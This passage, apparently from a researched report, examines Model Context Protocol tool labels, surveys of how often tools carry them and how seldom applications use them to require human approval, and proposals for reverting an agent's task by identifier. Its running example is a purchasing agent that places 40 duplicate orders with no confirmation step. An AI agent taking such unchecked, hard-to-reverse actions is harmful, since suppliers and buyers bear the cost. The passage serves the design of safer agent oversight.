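|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| Destructive | The tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds things | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no additional effect | False |
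| Open-world | The tool may deal with outside parties | True |

The labels don't specify how to compensate for an effect, the deadline for doing so, or the price. The destructive label can also lead an application to guard the wrong action. Placing an order only adds something, so a developer could honestly label the tool non-destructive. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project recommends this setting for additive operations in a March 2026 post about the labels. Canceling an order removes something and would count as destructive. An application that asks for confirmation only before destructive actions would let the agent place 40 duplicate orders without confirmation but require confirmation to cancel them.

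The idempotent label helps with a different problem, repeated requests. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), an application whose connection breaks before it receives the response must resend the request as a new one. If the order tool cannot recognize a repeat, the supplier may get the same order twice.

A deadline can go in the tool's free-text description. *Tools* (2026), a page of the Model Context Protocol specification, suggests this for things that expire, such as a shopping basket that lapses after 24 hours without activity. A language model can read the deadline there, but an ordinary program that schedules cancellations can't rely on finding it. A company that runs both the tool and the application can add its own deadline field, but other companies' applications will ignore it.

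*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8 percent of 2,766 tools had no labels. Of the 194 servers that offered these tools, 72 labeled every tool and 122 labeled none. Trofimov and Novikov found only 26 percent without labels, but they counted every tool on the servers they could reach instead of drawing a random sample.

Even a correct label often has no effect. According to the project's post, the labels are most commonly used to decide when to ask for confirmation. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of 41 popular open-source applications and developer kits. In 39 of them, labeling a tool destructive made no difference, and 32 had no approval step by default. Yao and colleagues also estimate that 90 percent of destructive tools do not ask for confirmation themselves. They count as destructive any tool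 that can irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

They also calculated the effect of stricter defaults. When they paired destructive tools with 25 applications, 60.7 percent of the pairs required no human approval. If every application asked for approval unless a label marked the tool as safe, that share would fall to 5.4 percent. But users would also be interrupted more often over harmless tools. Among tools their search had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the user has to answer a question would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 percent. Users who have to approve nearly everything may stop reading the requests.

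The Model Context Protocol project has not settled whether four labels for tool behavior are enough. Its *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, sets up a group to examine this, but the group can only make recommendations. The list of changes for the protocol's July 2026 version contains no new tool label.

### Undoing a task by its identifier

Mraz and colleagues propose a way for outside services to revert a whole task, in addition to tentative changes that an agent can still take back. The agent would send the task's identifier with every request, and the service would pass it on to any other service it uses. On request, the service would revert everything that carries the identifier. It would also declare the inverse of each operation and could make a change conditional on what the agent has read.

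For the purchasing agent, a single identifier for the two hours would be too coarse, because reverting the task would cancel the 80 correct orders along with the 40 duplicates. Mraz and colleagues propose nested identifiers, so that a service can revert part of a task. With an identifier for each order, the buyer could pick out the duplicates. A condition such as "only if no order for this item is open" might have prevented them. But no identifier can restore brass that has already been cut. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the only protection against such reactions is to control whether and when the other party sees the message.

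The proposal is a plan for future systems. Its supporting experiments use programming tasks, where agents can already work on separate copies of the files. Mraz and colleagues point out that supply chains have nothing comparable.

They also leave open how long a tentative change should last. If the suppliers dropped unconfirmed orders after an hour, all 60 orders from the agent's first hour would have lapsed by 11:00, including the correct ones. If the suppliers kept unconfirmed orders for a day, they would have to reserve stock for purchases that might never happen, and they could reasonably charge for it, as they do here with their 5-euro holds.
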